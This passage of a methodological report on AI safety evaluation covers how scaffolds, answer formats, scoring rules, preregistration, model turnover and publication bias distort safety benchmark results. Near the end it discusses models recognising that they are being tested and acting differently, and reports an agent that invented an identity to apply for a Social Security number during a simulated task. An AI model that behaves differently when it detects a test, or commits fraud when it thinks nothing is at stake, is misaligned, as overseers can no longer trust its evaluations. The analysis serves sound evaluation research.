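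The 7.3 pp drop applies to anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold, but much of it seems to come from how the scaffold handles multiple-choice questions. A deployed system that answers open questions would have no answer options to lose. It could still lose other parts of a request, such as a safety instruction or a warning sign in the user's message, but this experiment didn't measure that.

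### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items

The missing options led Gringras to test answer format separately. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, giving 4,400 answers.

| Benchmark | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
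| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 pp |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 pp |

The gaps on the safety benchmarks range from about 5 to 20 pp, so even the smallest is more than twice the ±2 pp margin. They can also change which model looks safest. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 came first in the multiple-choice version with 57.1%, but Opus came first in the open-ended version with 75.0%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2.

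Changing the format also changed the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. The safety gaps could mean that models behave better without a list of options, or that the judge scored more leniently than the program. The fall in MMLU scores suggests that the judge was not lenient on every benchmark, but it had different instructions for each one and could still have been lenient on the safety items. Some MMLU questions also made less sense without their options, and removing three of them shrank the gap in direct use from 8.8 to 6.0 pp.

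The questions about AI were meant to show whether the judge was lenient, but ten items are too few for this. The interval for their gap runs from −16 to +15 pp, which does not rule out enough leniency to explain the gaps on BBQ and TruthfulQA. Those two gaps also depend on few items. The 5.7 pp gap on TruthfulQA would appear if each model's result changed on fewer than two of the 30 questions. The sycophancy gap is harder to dismiss because it is large and based on 70 items.

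One part of the test compared direct use with a scaffold that gave the whole question to each of three workers and combined their answers. Both setups used the same format and scoring. In multiple choice, each produced 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100. In the open-ended version, the totals were 843 for direct use and 837 for the scaffold. The extra calls therefore made almost no difference to the totals when every worker saw the full question.

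### Scoring rules and specification curves

Scoring choices can change the results even when the model's answers stay the same. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers contained no readable choice. Leaving these answers out instead of counting them as unsafe reduces its loss on multiple-choice items from 14.7 pp to 10.7 pp. For Gemini with ReAct, the same change turns a 1.6 pp loss into a 0.6 pp gain.

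Refusal results are even more sensitive to the scoring method. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals with a list of keywords instead of the registered language-model judge. The two methods often disagreed (chance-corrected agreement was 0.35). On one exploratory measure of borderline requests, DeepSeek appeared 14.2 percentage points worse with keywords but 3.6 points better with the judge. Four of five exploratory findings would have been false, reversed or overstated with the keyword method.

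Some errors came from simple bugs. In a side test of agent frameworks, the scoring program looked for a single capital letter and sometimes mistook the pronoun "I" for the model's answer. Correcting this shrank the gap between two frameworks from 48 percentage points to 15. Gringras found the bug only by reading the answers alongside their scores.

To test how far such choices affect a conclusion, researchers can use a specification curve. They list the defensible ways to analyse the data, run every combination and plot the estimates in order. The main curve here has 18 combinations:

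3 sets of benchmarks × 3 sets of models × 2 ways to treat unreadable answers = 18

Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 analyses, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73. The critic's effect was significant in 15 and ReAct's in 12. A broader exploratory specification curve varied nine analysis choices and used five models. Map-reduce was significantly harmful in 91% of the combinations that included it. The sign of the critic's average effect depended on the analysis, since the main analysis found a small loss of safety but the critic significantly improved safety in 74% of its combinations in the exploratory curve.

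All these combinations use the same answers, so 18 significant results are not 18 independent confirmations. A specification curve also can't reveal a flaw present in every combination, such as the workers' lack of answer options in this study. The main curve varies only three of the 29 analysis choices listed in the plan.

### Whether an overall safety score is reliable

Because the benchmarks and scaffolds affect each model differently, it is unclear whether an average across them says anything stable about a model. The generalisability coefficient addresses this question. It estimates how much of the variation in the models' average scores comes from lasting differences between the models, as opposed to the particular tests that the evaluator chose. For this design it is

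G = V_m / (V_m + V_ms / n_s + V_mb / n_b + V_r / (n_s × n_b))

where V_m is the variance of the models' true averages, V_ms and V_mb measure how much the models' relative positions change between scaffolds and between benchmarks, and V_r is the remaining variation. The numbers of scaffolds and benchmarks, n_s and n_b, are both 4 here, with direct use counted as a scaffold. A coefficient of 1 means that the models would keep their relative positions on other tests of the same kind. A coefficient of 0 means that their positions on these tests say nothing about how they would do on others.

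The estimated coefficient is 0.251. V_m is about 0.00069, so the models' true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 pp. By this reference's calculation, the other terms in the denominator correspond to an error of about 4.5 pp. A model's average therefore depends more on the choice of tests than on lasting differences between models. Most of the instability comes from the benchmarks, and Gringras calculates that using 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise the coefficient only to 0.51.

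But the estimate is extremely uncertain because it comes from only five models. The calculation leaves out Gemini, which has no usable sycophancy data. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so an overall score could be anywhere from worthless to quite reliable. The estimate rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark. These results are a good reason not to base a deployment decision on such a score, but they don't prove that every overall safety score is unreliable.

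A low share of explained variance can also hide an important effect. The scaffold accounts for only 0.5% of the variation in individual answers, yet it caused a loss of 7.3 percentage points in one configuration. Because each answer is either safe or unsafe, most of the variation comes from differences between individual items and answers, and even an important change in the average explains little of it.

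### What changed between the versions

| Result | Version of June 2026 | October revision |
|---|---|---|
| Answers analysed | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| ReAct | −0.7 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Multi-agent critic | −0.6 pp, not significant | −0.8 pp, significant |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 pp | −7.3 pp |
| Sycophancy scores with the three scaffolds | +2.1 to +2.5 pp | +0.3 to +2.1 pp |
| Format gap on BBQ | +16.2 pp | +4.8 pp |
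| Generalisability coefficient | 0 (0 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0 to 0.879) |

The main result barely changed in the revision, but some secondary results did. The earlier paper opened with the claim that a model could score 83% on a bias benchmark and 99% on the same questions without answer options. In the revision, the open-ended score is still 99.2%, but the multiple-choice score rose to 94.3%, although multiple-choice answers were supposed to be easier to score.

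The coefficient of zero seems to have come largely from faulty data. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the study author's 2026 forum post about the early results, lists Gemini at 6.0% on sycophancy, the lowest of the six models. Gemini did well on the other benchmarks, so its rank appeared to depend heavily on the test. But those sycophancy answers came from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Recalculating with the old data still gives zero, so the change in the coefficient comes from removing faulty or missing records, most of which were Gemini's.

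The post also claimed that no overall safety score could achieve reliability above zero. Even the old data did not support this, because the interval extended to 0.752. Gringras's project page also called overall safety scores unreliable and attributed 40 to 89% of the map-reduce loss to the disrupted format. In the revised comparison, the share recovered ranges from 0 to 91%, and the paper no longer treats it as the effect of format alone.

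### What preregistration did not prevent

Preregistration achieved some of what it is meant to do. It fixed the equivalence margin, and it made failed predictions visible. Gringras had predicted, for example, that no scaffold would change TruthfulQA scores, but map-reduce lowered them by 19.3 pp. It did not prevent the following problems:

- Items that measured something else. The 500 registered "sycophancy" items asked for facts about the model, such as whether it uses self-attention (a standard component of language models). An addendum replaced them, and the originals became a control test of factual recall.
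- Answers from the wrong model. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied all 2,000 sycophancy answers recorded for Gemini 3 Pro. Another 66 records for GPT-5.2 had prompts that belonged to other items.
- A changed estimator. The plan specified a regression with a separate random effect for each test item. The paper uses a simpler logistic regression, with standard errors that allow for repeated use of the same items.
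- A conflict of interest in the software. Gringras built the evaluation pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test.
- A wrong setting. The plan allowed scaffolded models 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, but a configuration error set the limit at 1,024. Of the 625 empty answers that the analysis excluded, 519 had reached the output limit.
- Reused items. A separate registration for the experiment on review instructions promised fresh items, but all 600 had already appeared in the main data. The paper also doesn't run the tests registered for that experiment.

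Disclosure fixed these problems to different degrees. The wrong-model answers were the easiest to deal with because the records showed which model had produced them, so Gringras could remove them. Removing them left the study with no sycophancy result for Gemini 3 Pro. The scores alone would not have revealed the error, since 6.0% looked like an ordinary result for a sycophantic model.

The changed estimator probably matters little. The pooled effects are simple differences between percentages, and their intervals come from resampling the items, so neither depends on the regression. The p-values and odds ratios do depend on it, and readers can't compare them with results from the registered method. The earlier version stated that the registered model had failed to produce a stable fit and that other attempts gave the same estimates. According to the revision, no diagnostics from those fits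 survive.

The replacement sycophancy items are harder to judge. They measure the intended property, and keeping the wrong items would have been worse. But the study's most striking contrast, between Opus and Llama, comes from a benchmark that was not in the original plan, and the plan did not include a prediction that the two models would move in opposite directions. The contrast is too large to be chance, but it would be stronger evidence if it were predicted in advance and found again in a new study.

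The conflict of interest remains the least resolved problem. Without Opus's scores, the map-reduce effect shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 pp and remains highly significant, while the effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer significant. Opus's own scores therefore did not create the main result, but excluding them doesn't undo the many small decisions about prompts and scoring that Opus helped to make. Gringras rates the remaining risk from these decisions as medium. The earlier version also reported that none of 18 tests of the format result had failed, but an Opus agent had carried out several of the scoring checks without blinding or human review. The revision no longer gives an overall count of passes and failures.

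Disclosures can also be wrong. The June version stated that ReAct had no tools and that the critic scaffold allowed two rounds of revision, and it listed both as deviations from the registered plan. According to the October version, both followed the plan. A reader who relied on the June list would have misunderstood two of the three scaffolds.

The revision reports the same −7.3 pp as the June version, but this is not a replication because it reuses most of the original answers. Gringras released the code and calls for an independent replication with a pipeline built on a different model. Rerunning the code would test whether the numbers are reproducible but repeat any flaw in the prompts or scoring. A stronger replication would use new items and separately written scaffolds, and preregister the expected direction of the effect for each model.

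A joint exercise described in the forum post gives some outside support for the broader point that small technical choices affect scores. Government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results, which they traced to how their software read the answers and to limits on answer length. This makes the scoring problems in Gringras's study less surprising, but it doesn't test the effect of map-reduce or the contrast between Opus and Llama.

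## Whether a result holds for the next model

Developers replaced some of the models in Gringras's evaluation within months. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) lists release dates for three successors to GPT-5.2 within five months and two to Claude Opus 4.6 within four. An evaluation can therefore be accurate and still describe a model that few people use. Thomas and her coauthors treat this turnover as an opportunity, because a researcher can't tune an analysis to a model that doesn't exist yet.

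### Searching until a setting gives the wanted result

Trying one more prompt on a language model takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that this makes it easy to try many models, prompts and settings and report only the combination that worked. Statisticians call this p-hacking when the aim is a statistically significant result.

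Vaccaro uses anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it, to illustrate the problem. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

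Ordinary preregistration gives weak protection here. The model is already available, so a researcher can run every version first and register the winner afterwards.

### The protocol and its test

Thomas and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Develop the analysis on current models, with as much trial and error as necessary.
2. Register the final prompts, settings and statistical tests, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
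3. Wait until a company releases the first eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It can list model families and set limits on price, benchmark scores or the share of unreadable answers. It should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family.

To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the first, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by humans or AI. Public chatbots did not yet exist, so the correct share of AI reviews was presumably zero, and a share of 3% or more counted as a false result. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs, and a share of 53% or more counted as a false result.

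Researchers tried 11 configurations on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, then registered their plan on 25 March 2026. Six days later, xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had given a false result on the previous model, GPT-5.4, did not give one on Grok 4.20.

| Task | Configuration | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Leading prompt with rules for unclear cases | 4% | 2% |
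| Diaries | Plain prompt | 56% | 48% |
| Diaries | Plain prompt, narrower word choice | 55% | 50% |
| Diaries | Plain prompt, more random word choice | 54% | 58% |
| Diaries | Ten pairs at a time | 55% | 50% |
| Diaries | Ten at a time, narrower word choice | 53% | 52% |
| Diaries | Ten at a time, more random word choice | 55% | 46% |

Across all the models Thomas and colleagues tested, before and after registration, the next model failed to repeat the false result in 17 of 23 cases for reviews and 32 of 44 for diaries. A researcher who registered the most promising configuration would still have failed at least 60% of the time. When the team resampled the diaries to create a true difference, however, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did.

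### What seven cases can show

Six out of seven is 86%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49 to 97%. This interval is too narrow because the seven cases are not independent. Six of them use the same diaries, and all seven compare the same two models, so the registered test is closer to one observation of a model change than to seven.

The cases were also mild. With 100 diary pairs, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 59%, and none of the GPT-5.4 results reached it. A model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, but this means many of their "false results" may be noise. One of the six successes was a fall from 53% to 52%.

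Their full table of results supports this reading. For diaries, 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration reached 53%. Among configurations that had reached it on one model, 27% reached it again on the next. A false result on the old model therefore barely helped predict one on the new model, as one would expect if most false results were due to chance. For reviews, the corresponding figures were 12% and 26%, so some of those errors did persist.

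The protocol is less effective against errors that persist from one model to the next. The diary prompt that included worked examples gave a false result on 8 of 17 models, and in 5 of those 8 cases the next model repeated it. The examples may have biased many models in the same direction. This pattern was found only by looking back through the table, so it needs a separate test, but the protocol would not catch a prompt that biases every model.

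The registered test also had a small irregularity. It used GPT-5.4 as the comparison, but that model came out shortly before registration and was not on the registered list of pilot models. This choice did not make the result look better. If the test had used GPT-5.3, the latest model on the list, all five of GPT-5.3's false results would have disappeared on Grok 4.20.

The test reasonably supports the modest claim that committing to one configuration prevents many false results that a search would otherwise find. It can't show how well the protocol works against strong, deliberate manipulation, or for tasks other than simple two-way classification.

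### Models as research tools and models as subjects

Thomas and colleagues studied models as research tools. The number of AI-written reviews in a collection does not change when xAI releases a new model, so a result that disappears on the next model was probably wrong.

A safety evaluation usually tests a particular model. If an old model reveals dangerous information in 10% of conversations and its successor does so in 2%, both figures may be correct. A failure to replicate could mean that the first evaluator searched for a striking result, or that the developer fixed the problem. To tell these apart, an evaluator must run the registered evaluation on the old model too, preferably with new test items.

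The protocol applies more directly to automated judges, because a language model that scores another model's answers is a research tool, and the answers stay the same when the judge changes. An evaluator could register the judging prompt and score the stored answers with the next eligible model. The next model is also a fair test of claims about language models in general, such as "this scaffold lowers safety", because those claims are supposed to cover it.

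### How far published evaluations trail the best models

Academic papers often test models that are already behind the best ones available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a preregistered audit, searched 112,303 records and identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. It measured how far the best model in each paper trailed the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

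They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score (GPT-5 scores 150). The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, they followed their registered plan and assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The size of the gap depends heavily on that assumption.

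| Assumed test date | Median gap | Equivalent progress at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Only papers that state a date | 3.5 points | 3 months |
| 365 days before publication, if not stated | 3.8 points | 4 months |
| 180 days before publication, if not stated | 10.5 points | 10 months |
| Day of publication, if not stated | 14.8 points | 14 months |

The last column converts the gaps using the best models' average gain of 12.5 points a year. The 746 papers that state a date are not a random sample, since medical papers give one far more often than coding papers. The true median could plausibly lie anywhere in this range. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that a gap is almost guaranteed, because they compare each paper with the best model available.

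The growth of the gap is more informative. The gap widened by 4.07 points a year (interval 3.75 to 4.45), and it also widened under every assumption about dates and on two other capability scales. The models in papers are improving, but only about two-thirds as fast as the best ones. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) also reports a growing lag between a model's release and the study's publication.

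Many papers omit the settings too. Among those with readable full text, 21.2% of the papers on models with an optional reasoning mode stated whether it was on, and 5.6% of the papers on models that can use tools stated whether the models had tools. Only 1.2% reported every relevant setting that the audit checked. Yet 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor replaced the audit's registered extraction model with a cheaper one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which read all the abstracts. In a check, three models all agreed on a paper's main model 79.2% of the time, just below the registered minimum of 80%, but the researchers continued with the audit. These problems could shift the estimates somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a gap that grows in every field. The audit covers papers about capability, so the lag in safety research could differ.

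### What the lag does to a pooled estimate

A meta-analysis estimates an average over the models that researchers happened to test. If the property of interest changes with capability, that average is wrong for current models by roughly

error = b × gap,

where b is the change in the property per index point. Suppose, for illustration, that safe answers rise by 0.5 pp per index point. A gap of 10.45 points then makes the pooled rate 5.2 pp too low on the day of testing. If the analyst pools the studies a year later, the best models have gained another 12.5 points and the error grows to 11.5 pp. If safety falls as capability rises, the pooled rate is too high by the same amount.

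A meta-analysis's confidence interval does not include the error from applying its average to a newer model, and more studies of old models only narrow the interval around an outdated average. A single evaluation has a similar problem, but it is easier to see because the evaluation's narrow interval applies to one named version, which the developer may soon withdraw.

An analyst could correct for the models' age by fitting a line through the results against each model's capability. This is difficult when a paper lists the model only as "ChatGPT", because the analyst has to guess the version. Random errors in the recorded capability flatten the fitted line, so the analyst underestimates how much the property has changed. If these errors make up half of the variance in recorded capability, the estimated slope is half the true one.

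Poor records are also common outside academic papers. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, company reports and other sources. They found that 96.5% of the reported scores lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. A difference between an old score and a new one may therefore reflect who ran the test.

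### When old results still inform

Old results are most useful when they form a series. If evaluators run the same items with the same scoring on each generation, they can fit a trend and predict the next result. For a straight line through n generations, the standard error of that prediction is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where s is the typical scatter of results around the line, xᵢ are the past generations, x̄ is their average and x is the generation to predict. With evenly spaced generations and a scatter of 2 pp, the 95% prediction interval is:

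| Generations tested | Next generation | Two generations ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±9 pp | ±11 pp |
| 10 | ±6 pp | ±6 pp |

Five generations are enough to reveal a large change but not to predict a change of 2 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues. General capability has risen fairly steadily, but none of the studies discussed here estimates a comparable rate for a safety property, and some related patterns have already stopped holding. The fact-heavy prompt that made earlier models more persuasive made GPT-5 less persuasive. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a negative correlation between capability and misalignment in the first 21 models it examined, but no correlation in the next 19.

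Some results stay useful longer because they depend less on the model. The success rate of the internet-only group in the laboratory trial will still help researchers plan the next trial. In the medical trial, people left out symptoms when they described a case, and a newer chatbot will have the same problem unless it asks better questions. Evaluators who know the cause of a result also know what to check in later models. For example, any new model will struggle with a multiple-choice question if its scaffold hides the options.

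Models from the same company may also share weaknesses. In the review task, handling ten reviews at a time produced false results on Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but not on the OpenAI model released between the first two. Opus 4.7 did not have this problem, so a weakness shared by a company's earlier models still needs to be tested for in its next one.

### What a registration for an AI evaluation should fix

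Thomas and colleagues and Vaccaro both offer templates, which overlap on most points.

| Item | What the researcher records in advance |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and date of access, or the rule that selects a future model |
| Prompts | The full wording, including system instructions and examples |
| Settings | Randomness, answer length, time limits and number of retries |
| Development history | How many prompts and which models the researcher tried first |
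| Unusable answers | What counts as invalid or refused, and whether to retry or exclude it |
| Scoring | The formula, and the version and prompt of any automated judge |
| Analysis | The main outcome, the test and the rule for interpreting it |

The development history comes from Vaccaro's template. It matters because a researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have chosen which one to register based on its result. Dishonest researchers can understate how many they tried, but only by making a false statement on the record.

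Vaccaro asks for an exact model version, but Thomas and colleagues require a model that has no version number yet. Researchers can satisfy both by registering the rule for selecting the model first and adding the exact version once the model is released.

A single registered configuration is only one of thousands of possible ones. Vaccaro proposes registering a whole set of models, prompts and settings, along with the method for combining the results, and then reporting all of them. This is usually the better design for a safety evaluation because it also shows how much the result varies. However, it costs more to run, and the researcher must choose the set before knowing which variations matter.

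### Objections

The most practical objection is delay. If a researcher had registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for an eligible model from any of the four companies would have been about 10 days. Studying only one company's models takes longer. Anthropic's release dates imply an average wait of about four weeks for an eligible model. That is short for an academic paper, but a developer deciding whether to launch a model this week can't learn about it by testing its successor. The developer can instead register the evaluation before the final version of its own model is ready.

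Others see no point in registering an experiment that anyone can rerun for a dollar. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try many versions without reporting them all. Rerunning the published version confirms its numbers but doesn't reveal the versions the researcher discarded. This reply is convincing for claims about how often something happens or how large an effect is.

The case for preregistration is weaker for the discovery of new failures, which often depends on unplanned exploration. Gringras found the missing answer options by following up an unexpected loss, not by testing a registered prediction. Vaccaro's template allows exploration as long as the researcher labels it. One reproducible example is enough to prove that a model can fail in a certain way, however the researcher found it. Registration becomes important when someone claims that the failure is common or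 that a fix has removed it.

Researchers can also misuse the protocol by registering many configurations privately and publishing the one that works. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate registrations and that the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after an embargo. Neither safeguard stops someone who registers on several platforms or through colleagues.

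Some safety results are dangerous to publish. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an undated forum post, warns that if a registered study never appears, its absence could hint at a hazardous finding. The post also cites the effort of reviewing weak work and the need for many researchers to take part. It concludes that a dedicated registry is probably not worthwhile and suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead. Much of the reviewing effort comes from linking the registry to a journal that would review and publish every result. Registering a plan on an existing platform takes much less effort, and an embargo can keep sensitive details private for a time.

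## Choosing between the single evaluation and the pooled estimate

A developer with both kinds of evidence needs to know which estimate is probably closer to the truth. A single evaluation may come from an unusual configuration, while a pool of published studies may be biased. The calculation below, original to this report, shows how large the bias must be before the single evaluation becomes the better estimate.

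### The expected error of each estimate

Suppose the developer wants the average effect of an update across all the configurations in which people use the model. An estimate's expected squared error equals its squared bias plus its variance. *Complete Results*, an online comparison of meta-analysis methods, uses the square root of this quantity, called the typical error below, as its overall measure of performance.

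Assume that the large evaluation is unbiased and tests one configuration drawn at random from the range of interest. Its expected squared error is

tau² + s_L²,

where tau is the between-study spread and s_L is the evaluation's standard error. More prompts reduce s_L but not tau. For a pool of k independent small studies, each with its own configuration, the expected squared error is

b² + (tau² + s_S²) / k,

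where b is the pool's bias and s_S is the standard error of one small study. More studies reduce the second term but not the bias. The single evaluation is therefore the better estimate when

b > √(tau² + s_L² − (tau² + s_S²) / k).

If the quantity under the root is negative, the single evaluation is better even when the pool has no bias.

In the invented case from the first section, the true drop in safe answers is 2 pp and each of the twenty small studies has a standard error of 4.4 pp. The large evaluation's standard error was 0.7 pp with separate prompts for the two versions. If both versions answered the same 4,000 prompts, with the reduction from Miller's example, the standard error would be about 0.6 pp, and the table uses that figure.

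| Between-study spread (tau) | Bias above which one configuration is better than the pool | The same for six configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pp | 0.6 pp | any |
| 2 pp | 1.8 pp | any |
| 3 pp | 2.8 pp | 0.7 pp |
| 5 pp | 4.8 pp | 1.5 pp |
| 7 pp | 6.8 pp | 2.3 pp |

When configurations differ little, even a slight bias makes the pool the worse choice. A moderately biased pool can still be closer to the average than a single configuration if configurations differ a lot, because any one of them may be far from the average. Large values of tau are realistic, since the effects of map-reduce on the six models in Gringras's evaluation had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

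The last column assumes that the evaluator divides the same 4,000 prompts among six randomly chosen configurations. This replaces tau² with tau²/6 and leaves the sampling error about the same. At a tau of 5 pp, the typical error falls from 5.0 to 2.1 pp.

Selective publication can easily produce a bias of the size in the table. If journals published every significant drop and one in five of the other results, the pool's bias would be about 1.9 pp with a tau of 1 pp. That is three times the threshold, so the large evaluation would be better. With a tau of 5 pp, the same selection would produce a bias of about 4 pp, and the pool would be slightly better than an evaluation of one configuration but clearly worse than an evaluation of six.

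If the developer will deploy exactly the configuration that the large evaluation tested, the evaluation's typical error is 0.6 pp. The pool still estimates the average, so its error also includes the distance between that average and this configuration. Even without bias, the pool's typical error is 1.4 pp with a tau of 1 pp and 5.2 pp with a tau of 5 pp. Once tau exceeds 0.6 pp, adding studies cannot make the pool the better estimate.

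For a different configuration, also drawn at random, both squared errors grow by tau² and the thresholds stay the same. But developers seldom move to a random configuration, and similar configurations tend to have similar effects. With a tau of 5 percentage points, the single evaluation is more accurate than even an unbiased pool if the correlation between effects in the tested and intended configurations is above about 0.5.

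### Where the calculation can fail

Nobody knows b, and the usual ways to estimate it from the pool are unreliable. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, assume a degree of selection rather than estimating it with a selection model. They choose how many times more likely significant results in the expected direction are to be published than other results, then multiply the weight of the other studies by that ratio. Evidence from many meta-analyses can guide the choice. The paper cites earlier work that found mostly mild selection in medicine and psychology but more severe selection in developmental psychology, though the last finding came from only five meta-analyses.

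An analyst can try several ratios to see whether the decision changes. Suppose again that one in five of the other results reach print, with no variation between configurations. The average published drop is 3.8 pp. Reweighting gives 2.0 pp with the correct ratio of 5 and 1.6 pp with a ratio of 20. All three are below 5 pp, so a developer with a 5 pp margin does not need to know the ratio. But if every published study is significant, there are no other studies to reweight, and the estimate stays at 10.6 pp whatever ratio the analyst assumes.

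Tau is also uncertain, and selection can make it appear to be zero. An evaluation of several configurations gives a less biased estimate, but usually a rough one. If six configurations give an estimate of 5 pp, the true value could plausibly be from about 3 to 12 pp. The developer should therefore check whether the choice holds across a range of values for both tau and b.

The pooling formula also assumes that the studies' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, twenty studies carry about as much information as two independent ones, and the bias threshold at a tau of 5 pp falls from 4.8 to 1.4 pp. With a correlation of 0.1, the threshold falls only to 4.4 pp. Because shared prompts and judges correlate the errors, they favour the large evaluation even when they do not bias the pool.

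Squared error penalizes an overestimate of danger as much as an equally large underestimate. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, and an equivalence test before claiming that an effect is negligible. A cautious developer might accept a pooled estimate known to exaggerate danger, but this reasoning gives little help with published safety benchmarks because the direction of their bias is unknown.

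### When models recognise a test

Some errors affect both the single evaluation and the pool. One arises from evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Suppose the updated model gives 2 pp fewer safe answers in real use, but both versions recognise half of all test prompts and always answer those safely. The evaluation and the pool would then both show a drop of about 1 pp, so their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

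Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why extra tests may not help. If a model classifies its situation as a test and then follows one strategy throughout, every test measures that same strategy. Combining more tests then cannot reveal more about the model's safety than the strategy does.

There is some direct evidence that models notice artificial surroundings. National AI institutes tested two models as agents on tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks per language for each model. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that in English, at least two of one model's answers and five of the other's showed awareness of a simulation. One agent invented an identity and used it in an application for a US Social Security number, while warning that people should use such simulations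 responsibly.

Here, awareness of being tested went with harmful behaviour, perhaps because the agent thought nothing real was at stake. The more common worry is that a model behaves better when it detects a test, which would have the opposite effect on its score. The size of the error is also unknown, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Seah and colleagues attribute many of the cases to unrealistic tools and recommend more realistic ones. Records of the model's behaviour in actual use would be a more direct check, since they don't depend on a convincing test.

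### What zero failures can establish

An evaluation may find no failures when failures are rare. If a model fails independently with probability p on each prompt, the chance of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur applies it to safety benchmarks. No failures in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. No failures in the 4,000 prompts of the invented case would give about 0.075%.

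| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 4,000 prompts | Prompts needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost zero | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96% | about 300,000 |

A clean result can be strong evidence about common failures. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with twice the failure rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies those odds by only 1.3.

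The bound is weaker if the prompts are variations on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between answers to prompts from the same template, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from about 0.6% to 2%. Kaur regards this as an approximation and recommends modeling the dependence statistically for a final figure.

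Evaluators also need to state what they counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, so the figure does not give the share of answers that were harmful, which is what users would experience.

Most importantly, the bound covers only prompts like those in the test. A model could answer all 4,000 safely and still fail every time on a kind of request the evaluator left out. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows a gap between the tests and ordinary use, but it doesn't measure how far the tests are from real attacks, which matter more for the most serious harms.

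Pooling studies that found no failures can cover more kinds of prompts and tighten the upper bound on the failure rate, but only if the analyst has all the studies. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and teams publish only runs of 520 prompts with no failures. About 59% of runs will have no failures by chance, so twenty published studies imply that about 34 were run. Adding up the 10,400 published prompts gives an upper bound of about 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate, and the analyst could not detect the error from the twenty reports alone.

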